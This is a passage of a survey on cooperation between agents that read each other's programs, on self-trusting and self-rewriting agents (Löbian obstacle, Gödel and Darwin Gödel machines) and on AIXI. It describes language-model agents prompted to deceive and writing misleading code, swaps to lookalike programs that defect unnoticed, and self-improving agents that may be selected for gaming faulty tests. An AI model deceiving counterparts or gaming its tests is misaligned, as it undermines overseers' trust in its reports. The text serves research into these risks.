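Cooper and colleagues relate such programs to strategies in repeated games. The chain of simulations resembles a game that ends with probability ε after each round and in which the program plays tit for tat. Cooperation is stable in that game under the same condition, that ε is at most 2/3.

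With three players, the same method may never finish, because each program has to simulate two opponents, and each of those simulations may start two more. If ε is below 1/2, each simulation starts more than one new simulation on average, so they may multiply forever. If ε is 0.1, this happens with probability 8/9.

The proof method and the simulation method are compatible. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that an ε-grounded FairBot and a FairBot that searches for proofs also form a cooperative equilibrium. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, the proof-searching FairBot will cooperate, and the ε-grounded FairBot will copy it. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

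### Too many equilibria

Reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible but does not rule out defection, since two DefectBots are still in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues found three groups of equilibria among eight programs when players may choose between them at random. In one group the players always cooperate, and in another they always defect. In the third they both cooperate with probability 11/18 and each expect a payoff of 1.5. These figures rest on the assumption that proofs of failed searches do not fit within the budget.

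Players may also want different cooperative outcomes. In the agreement described earlier, the first player expects 2.5 and the second 0.5, and another text could reverse their roles. If each player submits the text that favours it, the texts don't match, both programs defect, and both players get 0. FairBot doesn't solve this problem either. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot turn other games into problems of coordination or bargaining, and leaves open how to resolve them. Agreement may be even harder when three players have to divide a prize and will lose it unless a majority accepts a division.

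### Is this the program that will run?

Program games assume that each player reads the program its opponent will use. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* calls this reliable exchange of programs the most artificial part of the setting, and does not conclude that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in real one-off dilemmas. People understand each other far less well than players in these games do. Governments and companies, which have written rules, may be closer to the setting. Cooper and colleagues suggest that program games could also describe language models, with the prompts people write as the programs. A prompt is easy to read, but the resulting behavior also depends on the model that interprets it.

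Duclaux and colleagues show how cooperation fails when players lack reliable information about each other's programs. Suppose a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently. If two players are cooperating, one of them can switch to a lookalike that defects. The opponent doesn't notice and keeps cooperating, so the player who switched gets 3 instead of 2. If both players can do this, the program game has no equilibrium outcomes beyond those of the ordinary game, at least when players choose their programs without randomising. Testing a program on sample inputs does not prevent such a switch if the program can behave differently on other inputs.

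Critch and colleagues answer that ordinary game theory also assumes some transparency. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is best given what the others do, so the players need accurate beliefs about each other. If they play only once, they have to get those beliefs by talking or by inspecting each other, and they could also reveal how they make decisions then. For example, two companies could examine each other's policies and staff, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. If each company's rule is to cooperate once it knows the other will, the statement is self-fulfilling and needs no contract to enforce it.

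This answer understates how much more the companies need to know. A player who announces its part in an ordinary Nash equilibrium has no reason to do anything else if it expects the others to do their part, so the others can often believe it without an inspection. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that announces a cooperative rule would gain by secretly abandoning it after the inspectors leave. The inspectors would therefore have to establish both what the rule is and that the company cannot change it before acting.

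## What do experiments with readable programs show?

The theory of program games assumes that players can work out what an opponent's program will do. For most programs this is hard. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Analysing the code was so difficult that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

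Language models can read code, and researchers have begun to use them as readers, programmers and judges in games between readable programs. Other researchers have simulated populations of simple programs, and can prove how these programs will behave.

### Can language models predict what a program will do?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested twelve language models on 239 Python programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then ran the programs to find the right answers.

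OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 87.6 per cent correct. Its score was 88.0 per cent when the code had no comments and no informative class names, and 84.2 per cent when random strings replaced every name. Models that don't reason by default improved greatly when asked to think step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict than deterministic ones.

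Random guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, and the test uses the simplest possible opponent. FairBot has to determine how its opponent responds to FairBot, which is harder. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

Players can sustain cooperation despite a fair number of honest mistakes in classifying programs. Suppose a player cooperates with every program it classifies as a conditional cooperator, and misclassifies 12 per cent of programs of every kind. With the earlier payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for a lone defector, two such players would average 1.76 each, while a player who always defects against one of them would average only 0.36. But an opponent could also write code to mislead the reader, and we can't infer how often that would work from the error rate on ordinary programs.

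### Language models that write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, play against each other by writing programs. In each of a match's ten stages, both agents described a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program. The two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of a game. From the second stage on, each agent could also study its opponent's previous program.

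The agents played two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one of those coins. Some agents were prompted to be purely self-interested, others to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped.

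Agents of every type generally scored highest against the cooperative agents, which the self-interested and deceptive agents exploited to a moderate degree. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. According to classifications by another language model, GPT-4o, deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences. After the first stage, GPT-4o found a link between an agent's program and its opponent's previous one in all but 9.9 per cent of cases.

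The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. They became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where many ended up as variants of tit for tat, and more complex in the Coin Game. One deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move before choosing.

The Prisoner's Dilemma results are weak evidence that language models can reach cooperation by reading programs. In a ten-round game, a program can reward and punish past moves without looking at any code, and most of the programs eventually did this. A single-round game would be a better test.

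In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model, o4-mini, read one player's program before play and write the best reply it can for the other player. The model revises the reply using scores and error messages, and then the players swap roles. The finished programs do not read each other.

The programs reached the best outcome almost at once in three games where both players always receive the same payoff. In one of these games, the best pair of actions gives each player a payoff of 11, but both can lose 30 if one player picks the wrong action. The method was much less reliable in a grid world where two players must collect food together. Some programs failed to run, and average performance fell in the later steps, so the procedure returned the best pair of programs it had found, which came from step 16.

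In games with a common payoff, the best outcome is already an equilibrium even if no player reads another's program, because nobody gains by defecting from it. The experiment shows that a language model can coordinate with a program it has read, but it doesn't test whether the model can sustain cooperation when it would gain by defecting.

### Strategies written in prose

Glass replaces code with short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the recipient or keeps them all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Utility is logarithmic, so 60 units are worth 4.11 and 30 are worth 3.43. Sharing reduces the dictator's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much.

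Each of nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself. The table lists six of them, with the number of times each shared and the number of times a dictator shared with it.

| Strategy | Rule as dictator | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with me | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, except those that are too generous | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
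| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat an unconditional sharer | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with strategies that reciprocate | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| Generous | Always share | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Selfish came last of the nine strategies because only Generous shared with it. Generous came eighth because several strategies took from it. For six of the nine, another strategy in the pool does at least as well against every opponent and better against some. The exceptions are Mirror, the coalition and Chivalry.

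When Mirror meets its own copy, the Mirror document is consistent with both sharing and taking. Two FairBots in the same position cooperate because of Löb's theorem. Claude decided to share, and Glass attributes this choice to the judge rather than to the strategy.

Other judges mostly agreed with Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decision in 79 of the 81 cases and Claude Fable 5 in 78. All the disagreements were about borderline cases, such as whether two other strategies in the pool are so generous that the coalition should take from them.

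Rules about how a recipient treats third parties can lead cooperative strategies to take from each other. The coalition and Chivalry both share with ordinary cooperators and punish Selfish. But the coalition takes from Generous, because Generous rewards taking by sharing with Selfish, and Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. As a result, the coalition and Chivalry take from each other.

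Glass suggests that language models that defect in one-off dilemmas might cooperate if they could read each other's policies. His tournament can't confirm this, because the model applies strategies it did not choose. The ranking also depends on the nine strategies in the pool, since here too no strategy is best against every opponent.

### Which programs spread through a population?

Program games have many equilibria, and one way to compare them is to let successful programs become more common. In the standard model, *replicator dynamics*, a program with share x of the population changes its share at the rate

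x × (its expected payoff − the population's average payoff).

In a population of FairBots and DefectBots, a FairBot gets 2 from another FairBot, and both programs get 0 in every other pairing. If FairBots have share x, a FairBot's expected payoff is 2x and the population's average payoff is 2x², so the FairBots' share grows at the rate 2x²(1 − x). This rate is positive whenever both programs are present, so any starting share of FairBots, however small, will eventually take over, even though universal defection is also an equilibrium.

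Duclaux and colleagues ran this model on their eight programs. The programs have three groups of equilibria, which contain 21 extreme equilibria (those that are not mixtures of others). Every simulated population started with randomly drawn shares of the programs and ended in full cooperation. DupocBot sometimes survived alone, but more often it coexisted with CooperateBot and with TitForTatBot, which does whatever its opponent would do against CooperateBot. All three cooperate with each other and earn the same, so their shares stop changing.

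DupocBot protects such a population from defectors. DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, but no program earns more against DupocBot than DupocBot does. In every fully cooperative equilibrium of the eight-program game, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

The proportion of populations that reach full cooperation depends somewhat on the library. Of the four overlapping libraries that Duclaux and colleagues tried, three always led to full cooperation, and the one with ten programs did so in 97.5 per cent of runs. The outcomes of two pairings among the eight programs depend on the open question about how long it takes to prove that a search fails. If the answer is the opposite of what Duclaux and colleagues assume, 95.9 per cent of populations reach full cooperation. They proved the outcome of each pairing, or how it depends on the open question, but the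 percentages come from simulation and hold only for these libraries.

Deception did better when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied the same dynamics to their language-model agents. They used average payoffs from the earlier matches, so the competing types were prompts rather than fixed programs. In the Coin Game, the self-interested agents always took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting shares. Unlike DupocBot, the cooperative agents had no guarantee against exploitation.

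Glass used a related model in which a strategy's proportion of the population depends exponentially on its expected payoff. When selection was strong, 79.6 per cent of 2,000 random starts led to equal proportions of Mirror, the coalition and the conditional cooperator, with Generous almost extinct. The rest led to a population in which Chivalry and Generous both survived. Almost everyone shared in both outcomes, so the starting proportions determined which norm prevailed but hardly affected total welfare. But Selfish took over if the utility of half the endowment was less than half the utility of all of it.

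### What if programs know only part of each other?

Players often have some information about an opponent without having its full code. They may know its model family or be able to question it. Duclaux and colleagues represent this by giving each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to every program the opponent might have submitted. The belief depends on the program actually submitted. At one extreme, it identifies that program exactly. At the other, it is the same whatever the opponent submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

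In this setting, a version of DupocBot adds up the probabilities of all the programs it can prove would cooperate with it. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level of caution, α. Opponents can exploit this version because a program that looks like a cooperator under the belief may still defect.

Duclaux and colleagues use this model to prove the earlier result about players who can switch to lookalike programs. A player can hide every change in behaviour if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any action, another program looks the same to the opponent and takes that action on that belief. In a pure equilibrium, such a player already makes a best reply to the opponent's action. Otherwise it could gain by switching to a lookalike that does, because the opponent's program would receive the same belief and act as before. So if both players can hide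 every change, their actions form an equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, players can still reach any pure equilibrium of the original game by submitting programs that always take the same action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player with this ability is enough to rule out cooperation. That player must defect, because defecting is always the best reply. The other player would get −1 by cooperating but can guarantee at least 0 by always defecting, so it defects too.

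Duclaux and colleagues return to the eight programs to test how cooperation changes as a signal removes more of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. Some signals reflect how similarly programs behave, and others how similar their code is. With signals about behaviour and α set at 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection when the signal removes 47 per cent of the uncertainty. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it.

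Less cautious programs need less information to cooperate. With α at 0.5, the information required is 14 per cent for signals about behaviour and 7 per cent for signals about code. With α at 1, cooperation requires complete information. These sharp thresholds depend on the assumption about proofs of failed searches. Under the opposite assumption, populations still cooperate when they have enough information, but there is no single threshold. There is also no theorem that more information always helps, because more information also changes what the programs do.

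What a signal reveals about a program can matter more than how much information it carries. For example, suppose eight equally likely programs form four pairs, and the two programs in each pair always take opposite actions. A signal that identifies only the pair removes two of the three bits of uncertainty about the program. But each player can hide any change of action by switching to the other program in the pair, so mutual defection is the only outcome of a pure equilibrium.

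In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues study games in which each program receives a single number for how similar it is to its opponent and sets its probability of cooperating based on that number. Unlike the beliefs in the model above, this number depends on both programs.

If the measure is exact, a program that cooperates only with a perfect match behaves like CliqueBot. If the measure always recognises identical programs but also reports a perfect match for a different program with probability q, a player who switches to a defecting program expects a payoff of 3q, so cooperation is stable if q is at most 2/3. Accepting near matches as well would let the program cooperate with harmless rewrites of itself, which CliqueBot can't do, but the program could also end up cooperating with a near-copy whose only difference is that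 it defects.

### When the program is a neural network

A neural network computes its outputs from a long list of numerical weights. Lin and colleagues explain why one network can't easily use another's weights as input. There may be billions of weights, and a network large enough to process them all would be even harder for its opponent to read. Different weights can also produce the same policy. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list but not the network's behaviour, and even ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. A program that compared weights the way CliqueBot compares text could therefore reject a network with exactly the same policy.

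The theorem about hidden changes applies to networks as well as written programs, because it assumes only that each program in a finite set always returns an action. It is difficult to establish whether a network's owner can hide a change. Testing the network can prevent the owner from hiding one only if the network cannot distinguish the tests from real play.

Cooperation by proof is much harder to transfer to neural networks, because DupocBot would defect against any network unless it found a short proof that the network cooperates. Simulation is more promising, since a program like ε-grounded FairBot can run its opponent without analysing how it works. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a wide gap between their programs and large neural networks, and suggest that methods for interpreting a network's internal computations could help close it. Their thresholds, such as 48 per cent, are specific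 to the eight programs.

The experiments with language models avoid the problem of reading weights because the networks write or interpret text that others can read. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, the submitted code determines every move, and in Glass's tournament, a separate model applies each document. If an agent could publish a strategy and then decide whether to follow it, opponents would again need to know about the agent's network.

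Training may not lead agents to a cooperative equilibrium, even where transparency makes one possible. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a 2020 study by A. Hutter in which agents that were fully transparent to each other learned by trial and error but did not converge on cooperation.

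## How can an agent trust a program it writes or becomes?

A player in a program game may worry that its opponent's published program is not the one that will run. An agent that writes its own *successor* (a separate agent or a new version of itself) knows exactly what the program is, but it has to decide whether to run the program and may not know what it will do.

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and must never flood the valley below. It has written a better planner and could let that planner control the gates. To check the planner's actions one by one, the program would have to work out what the planner would do in every state of the river. But a program that could do that could already plan as well as the planner, just as someone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play those moves herself.

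In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) ask how an agent can reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself, a problem they named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with the *Vingean principle* that a theory of trust must allow for a successor whose actions the agent cannot predict. The agent therefore has to approve the successor's program for some general property, such as never opening a gate without first proving that this is safe. The agent would learn more from the successor's policy, but it has only the program that will compute that policy.

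### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes how it works:

1. The designer writes an initial program with two parts, a problem solver that acts in the environment and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The program also contains axioms about the hardware, the environment, the cost of each computation, the utility function and the initial program itself.
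2. The proof searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. These programs can also write candidate rewrites.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to the candidate at a certain time gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
4. If it finds one and the time hasn't passed, the machine waits until then and hands control to the candidate. The candidate may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

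"Leaving the program as it is" includes continuing to search, so the machine doesn't automatically accept the first improvement it finds. Suppose it earns 1 unit per step and has a million steps left. One rewrite would double its income but delete the proof searcher, yielding 2,000,000 in total. Suppose the axioms also imply that the searcher, if left running, would need 10,000 steps to find a way to triple the original income. Waiting is then worth 10,000 + 990,000 × 3 = 2,980,000, so the machine rejects the rewrite. A version that doubled the income and kept the searcher running at the same speed would be worth 2,990,000, and the machine could accept it.

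According to Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. For this to hold, the axioms must also describe the machine and its surroundings correctly, because consistent axioms can still be false.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any change it cannot prove is an improvement, and that in some environments it could never prove one. He expects other cases to be easy. For example, the machine may be able to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief interruption without calculating the expected utility of either making the change or leaving the subroutine alone.

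The search can also take far too long. Schmidhuber shows that if some technique finds a proof quickly, the searcher needs at most a fixed multiple of that technique's time, but the multiple depends on how many instructions the technique contains. For a technique made of 20 instructions, each chosen from ten possibilities, it can be around 10^20. The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to reduce this delay, but it first has to use the slow searcher to find a proof that justifies the rewrite.

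A rewrite that keeps a proof searcher raises another difficulty, because the new program will rewrite itself in turn. Schmidhuber points out that a proof in favour of such a rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. This is true of any proof the machine finds, but it doesn't show that the machine can find one. To find one, the machine may have to prove that whatever the new searcher proves will be true.

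### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward way to formalise such agents is obstructed by Löb's theorem.

Let S(b) mean that action b does not flood the valley. The dam program uses a formal system T and takes action b only if T proves S(b). It is trying to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. As before, □ means "T proves".

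1. The program knows its successor's code, so T proves that if the successor takes action b, then □S(b).
2. To approve the successor, the program needs to prove that if the successor takes b, then S(b).
3. It could get from one to the other if T proved □S(b) → S(b) for every action b.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □S(b) → S(b) only if it also proves S(b).

The program can therefore prove the missing statement only for actions that it can itself prove safe, so it must still check actions one by one. If T proved the statement for every action, it would also prove every action safe, including opening all the gates during a storm.

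The result is odd because the program would take any action it had proved safe, yet it cannot approve another program on the grounds that the other program follows the same rule. It has the same difficulty with its own future. When deciding whether to leave itself running until tomorrow, it needs to know that what it proves tomorrow will be true.

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. A designer can take a system T₀, such as the Peano axioms, and form a stronger system T₁ by adding, for each sentence φ, the axiom that φ is true if T₀ proves φ. An agent that uses T₁ can then approve a successor that uses T₀. But T₁ cannot prove the same thing about its own proofs, so the successor must be mathematically weaker than the agent that built it, even if it runs faster and plans better.

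### Longer and endless chains

The designer can repeat the construction to get T₂, T₃ and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor with T₉₉, which can approve one with T₉₈. After a hundred rewrites the agent has only T₀ and cannot approve another successor of the same kind. Starting at a higher level only postpones this. An agent that starts with a million levels and rewrites itself once a second reaches T₀ in less than 12 days.

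Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about endless chains of systems in which each proves that the next is sound (that it proves only true statements). If the systems extend the Peano axioms, they have only "nonstandard" models, which contain infinitely large numbers as well as the ordinary whole numbers. The systems therefore cannot all be true of the ordinary whole numbers alone.

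An agent that trusts its successors in this way can put things off forever. Suppose it wants someone to press a button eventually, and at each step it can press the button or leave it to its successor. It knows that the successor will act only on a proof that the button will be pressed, and it trusts that proof, so it leaves the button alone. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody presses it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the *procrastination paradox*. In a nonstandard model, the statement that someone eventually presses the button can be true because the press happens at an infinitely large step, which no real agent reaches.

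A discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests that discounting the future might help. Suppose pressing the button is worth 1 now and 10 per cent less with each step of delay. An agent that leaves the button to its successor should then value the situation at 0.9 times what the successor will. If all the successors leave it too, the value after n delays is at most 0.9^n, which shrinks towards zero, so the agent does better to press the button now. Without discounting, every agent in the chain can consistently expect a value of 1 while leaving the button to the next. But discounting also implies that a wonderful civilisation lasting some finite time is almost as good as one that lasts forever, and the discussion leaves open whether we should accept that.

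Another approach, *parametric polymorphism*, lets every agent in the chain use the same system. The approach adds a constant κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and a rule that if κ is above 0, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The rule has no effect when κ is 0, so the system is true for κ = 0. Anything the system proves about κ therefore holds for 0, which is all the rule requires when κ is 1, so the system is also true for κ = 1. The same argument covers every later number.

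The dam program now takes an action only if it can prove that the valley will stay dry for κ more steps. Its successor will apply the same standard one step later. By the rule, the successor's proof guarantees κ − 1 dry steps, so the program only has to check the first step itself, or nothing if κ is 0. The program can therefore approve a successor just like itself, and so can every later version.

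Parametric polymorphism also prevents procrastination. An agent that had to prove that someone will press the button within κ steps could not put off pressing it, since κ might be 0. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* credits both this method and the consistency waterfall with avoiding the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. In the consistency waterfall, each system proves only that the next one is consistent. That is enough to trust a proof that the valley will never flood, because if it did, the successor's system could in principle disprove the claim by retracing the events. It isn't enough to trust a proof that someone will eventually press the button, because no finite number of steps without a press would disprove that.

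The drawback of parametric polymorphism is that an agent cannot fully trust even its own past results. If it finds in its memory a proof that a bridge is safe, it can conclude only that the bridge is safe if κ is above 0, which it can never prove. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* lists this kind of self-trust among the remaining difficulties.

### Trust from probabilities

Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that maximises expected utility may avoid the obstacle. Demski and colleagues try to prove that some such agents trust themselves. They say one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. A design *tiles* if its earlier versions trust its later ones. The definition of trust also applies to people deciding whether to trust an AI system, and to a system that lets people make their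 own decisions about it. Causal decision theory doesn't tile, because before the prediction is made, a causal agent facing Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to take one box.

Demski and colleagues first consider an updateless agent that chooses a whole policy at once. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it. If payoffs depend only on behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Any theorem like this needs an assumption of this kind, because otherwise agents could receive lower payoffs just for not modifying themselves. But this agent has already chosen all its actions, so it doesn't have to trust a later decision.

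An updateless agent that chooses each action separately does have to trust its other decisions, even though it sometimes shouldn't. It can get stuck making the worse choice in both cases, like the agent that took $10 instead of $20 because it expected to do the same if the coin had landed the other way. Such an agent would prefer to rewrite itself to make the better choice in both cases.

To prove that this second agent tiles, Demski and colleagues assume that it has no such coordination problems. In their most realistic theorem, a rewrite can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent knows that its later self will choose whatever maximises expected utility, but not which action that will be. Under these and some further assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

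Another assumption is that the agent expects its later choice to be at least as good as the best option it can identify now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it nearly violates the Vingean principle. The agent must also assign probabilities to its own probabilities. Paul Christiano and others have proposed a way to do this without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out.

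Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches and hope to replace these assumptions with something closer to logical induction. This is difficult because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and an updateless agent acts on its early beliefs.

### Testing rewrites instead of proving them

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version of the Gödel machine was feasible until agents based on powerful language models appeared. These newer systems test whether their rewrites are improvements instead of proving it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that determines how the agent uses the model. The program gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent can rewrite the program but not the model.

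The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies its own test records, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent then attempts ten coding tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code. Promising agents go on to harder testing with up to 200 tasks.

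Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified requires changes to existing Python projects, while Polyglot mostly requires new code in several programming languages. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the original agent and by the best agent from each run.

| Run used | Test | Original agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
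| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |

The agents improved by learning to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, and by making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best one. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. In another run, the system kept only the latest working agent, so a bad rewrite held back everything that came after it. On SWE-bench, the line of agents that led to the best one included two that scored worse than their parents.

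A parent in this system never has to trust its successor, because the parent stays in the archive and a bad rewrite harms only one branch. The system relies instead on a fixed procedure, which the agents cannot change, to choose parents and run the tests. Zhang and colleagues also ran every agent in an isolated environment with time limits, and reported no harmful behaviour.

Related systems change different parts of this design. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, since the agent's own score can be a poor predictor of theirs. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. Gödel Agent alters its own code as it runs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Gödel Agent and a later system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.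 This gives them more ways to improve, but people who rely on them can count on less of the system staying fixed.

### How good were the tests?

Choosing the best of many agents by score tends to exaggerate the improvement, because some agents do well by luck. The best agent solved 38.0 per cent of the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, but 30.7 per cent of the full set. The original agent solved about 14 per cent of each.

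Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that all its tasks were solvable. OpenAI has since audited 138 of its problems, the 27.6 per cent of the set that models often failed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report that at least 59.4 per cent of those problems, or about one in six of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

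Memorised answers alone cannot explain the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, because the agent used the same model before and after. But better tools might help a model use an answer it has memorised. Faulty tests can also lead the selection to favour agents that guess what a test expects over agents that write correct code. The improvement on Polyglot by the agent from the SWE-bench run is therefore better evidence that its rewrites were useful. The evidence from testing the Polyglot run's agent on SWE-bench is weak, since a rise from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent is only nine tasks in 200 and could be due to chance.

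Even good tests cannot rule out rare failures. If a new dam controller gets through 200 randomly chosen simulated storms without a flood, we can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of such storms would lead to a flood under its control. The risk also grows with the number of rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a dangerous fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault after 80 rewrites is 55 per cent. An archive of earlier versions helps only if someone notices the fault before it does damage.

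## How can an agent's model of the world contain the agent's own program?

A program that controls a dam runs on a computer that the river can flood. To model the valley completely, the program would have to model the computer, itself and whatever it is about to do. Most formal theories avoid this difficulty by placing the agent outside the world it reasons about. The best-developed theory of this kind is AIXI, and most attempts to put the agent back into the world start from it.

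### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is an ideal agent for an environment it knows nothing about. At each step it takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. It tries to maximise its total reward over a life of m steps.

AIXI considers every program that might be computing its environment. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. At step t, AIXI chooses

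argmax_{a_t} Σ_{e_t} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the last sum runs over the programs that output the percepts e_1 to e_m when given the actions a_1 to a_m. Programs that disagree with what AIXI has already seen drop out.

Suppose AIXI is on its last step and only two programs fit its history. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right. The other is 12 bits long and gives 0 for left and 3 for right. The shorter program has four times the weight of the longer one, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for right, and AIXI goes left. If it had more steps left, it would learn from the reward which program was correct and act on that from then on.

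AIXI's model of the world does not include AIXI itself, and more computing power would not change that. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) nevertheless presents AIXI as a gold standard for practical programs to approximate, and as a theory that reduces the conceptual problems of AI to computational ones.

No computer can run AIXI, because that would require adding up the weights of all the programs it considers, and no general method can identify every program that never produces another output. AIXI's hypotheses are all ordinary programs that a computer can run. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses. If a 1,000-bit program computes the true environment, AIXI's prediction errors over its whole life have an expected total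 of at most about 1,000 bits. This guarantee does not apply when the environment contains another AIXI, and the first AIXI's predictions may never become accurate.

AIXI also treats its actions as coming from outside the environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as believing that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. This belief appears in AIXI's formula as a "max" over actions at every later step.

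Suppose a machine runs a close approximation of AIXI and gets a reward of 1 per step by pressing the correct one of two buttons. With 100 steps left, a technician offers it an immediate reward of 5 for letting him replace its program with one that always presses the wrong button. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will go on choosing the best action, so accepting seems to be worth 105 and refusing 100. The machine accepts and gets only 5. Under one of its hypotheses, the correct button stops giving reward after the replacement, but that hypothesis requires a longer program, and nothing the machine has seen favours it.

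### Agents inside the world

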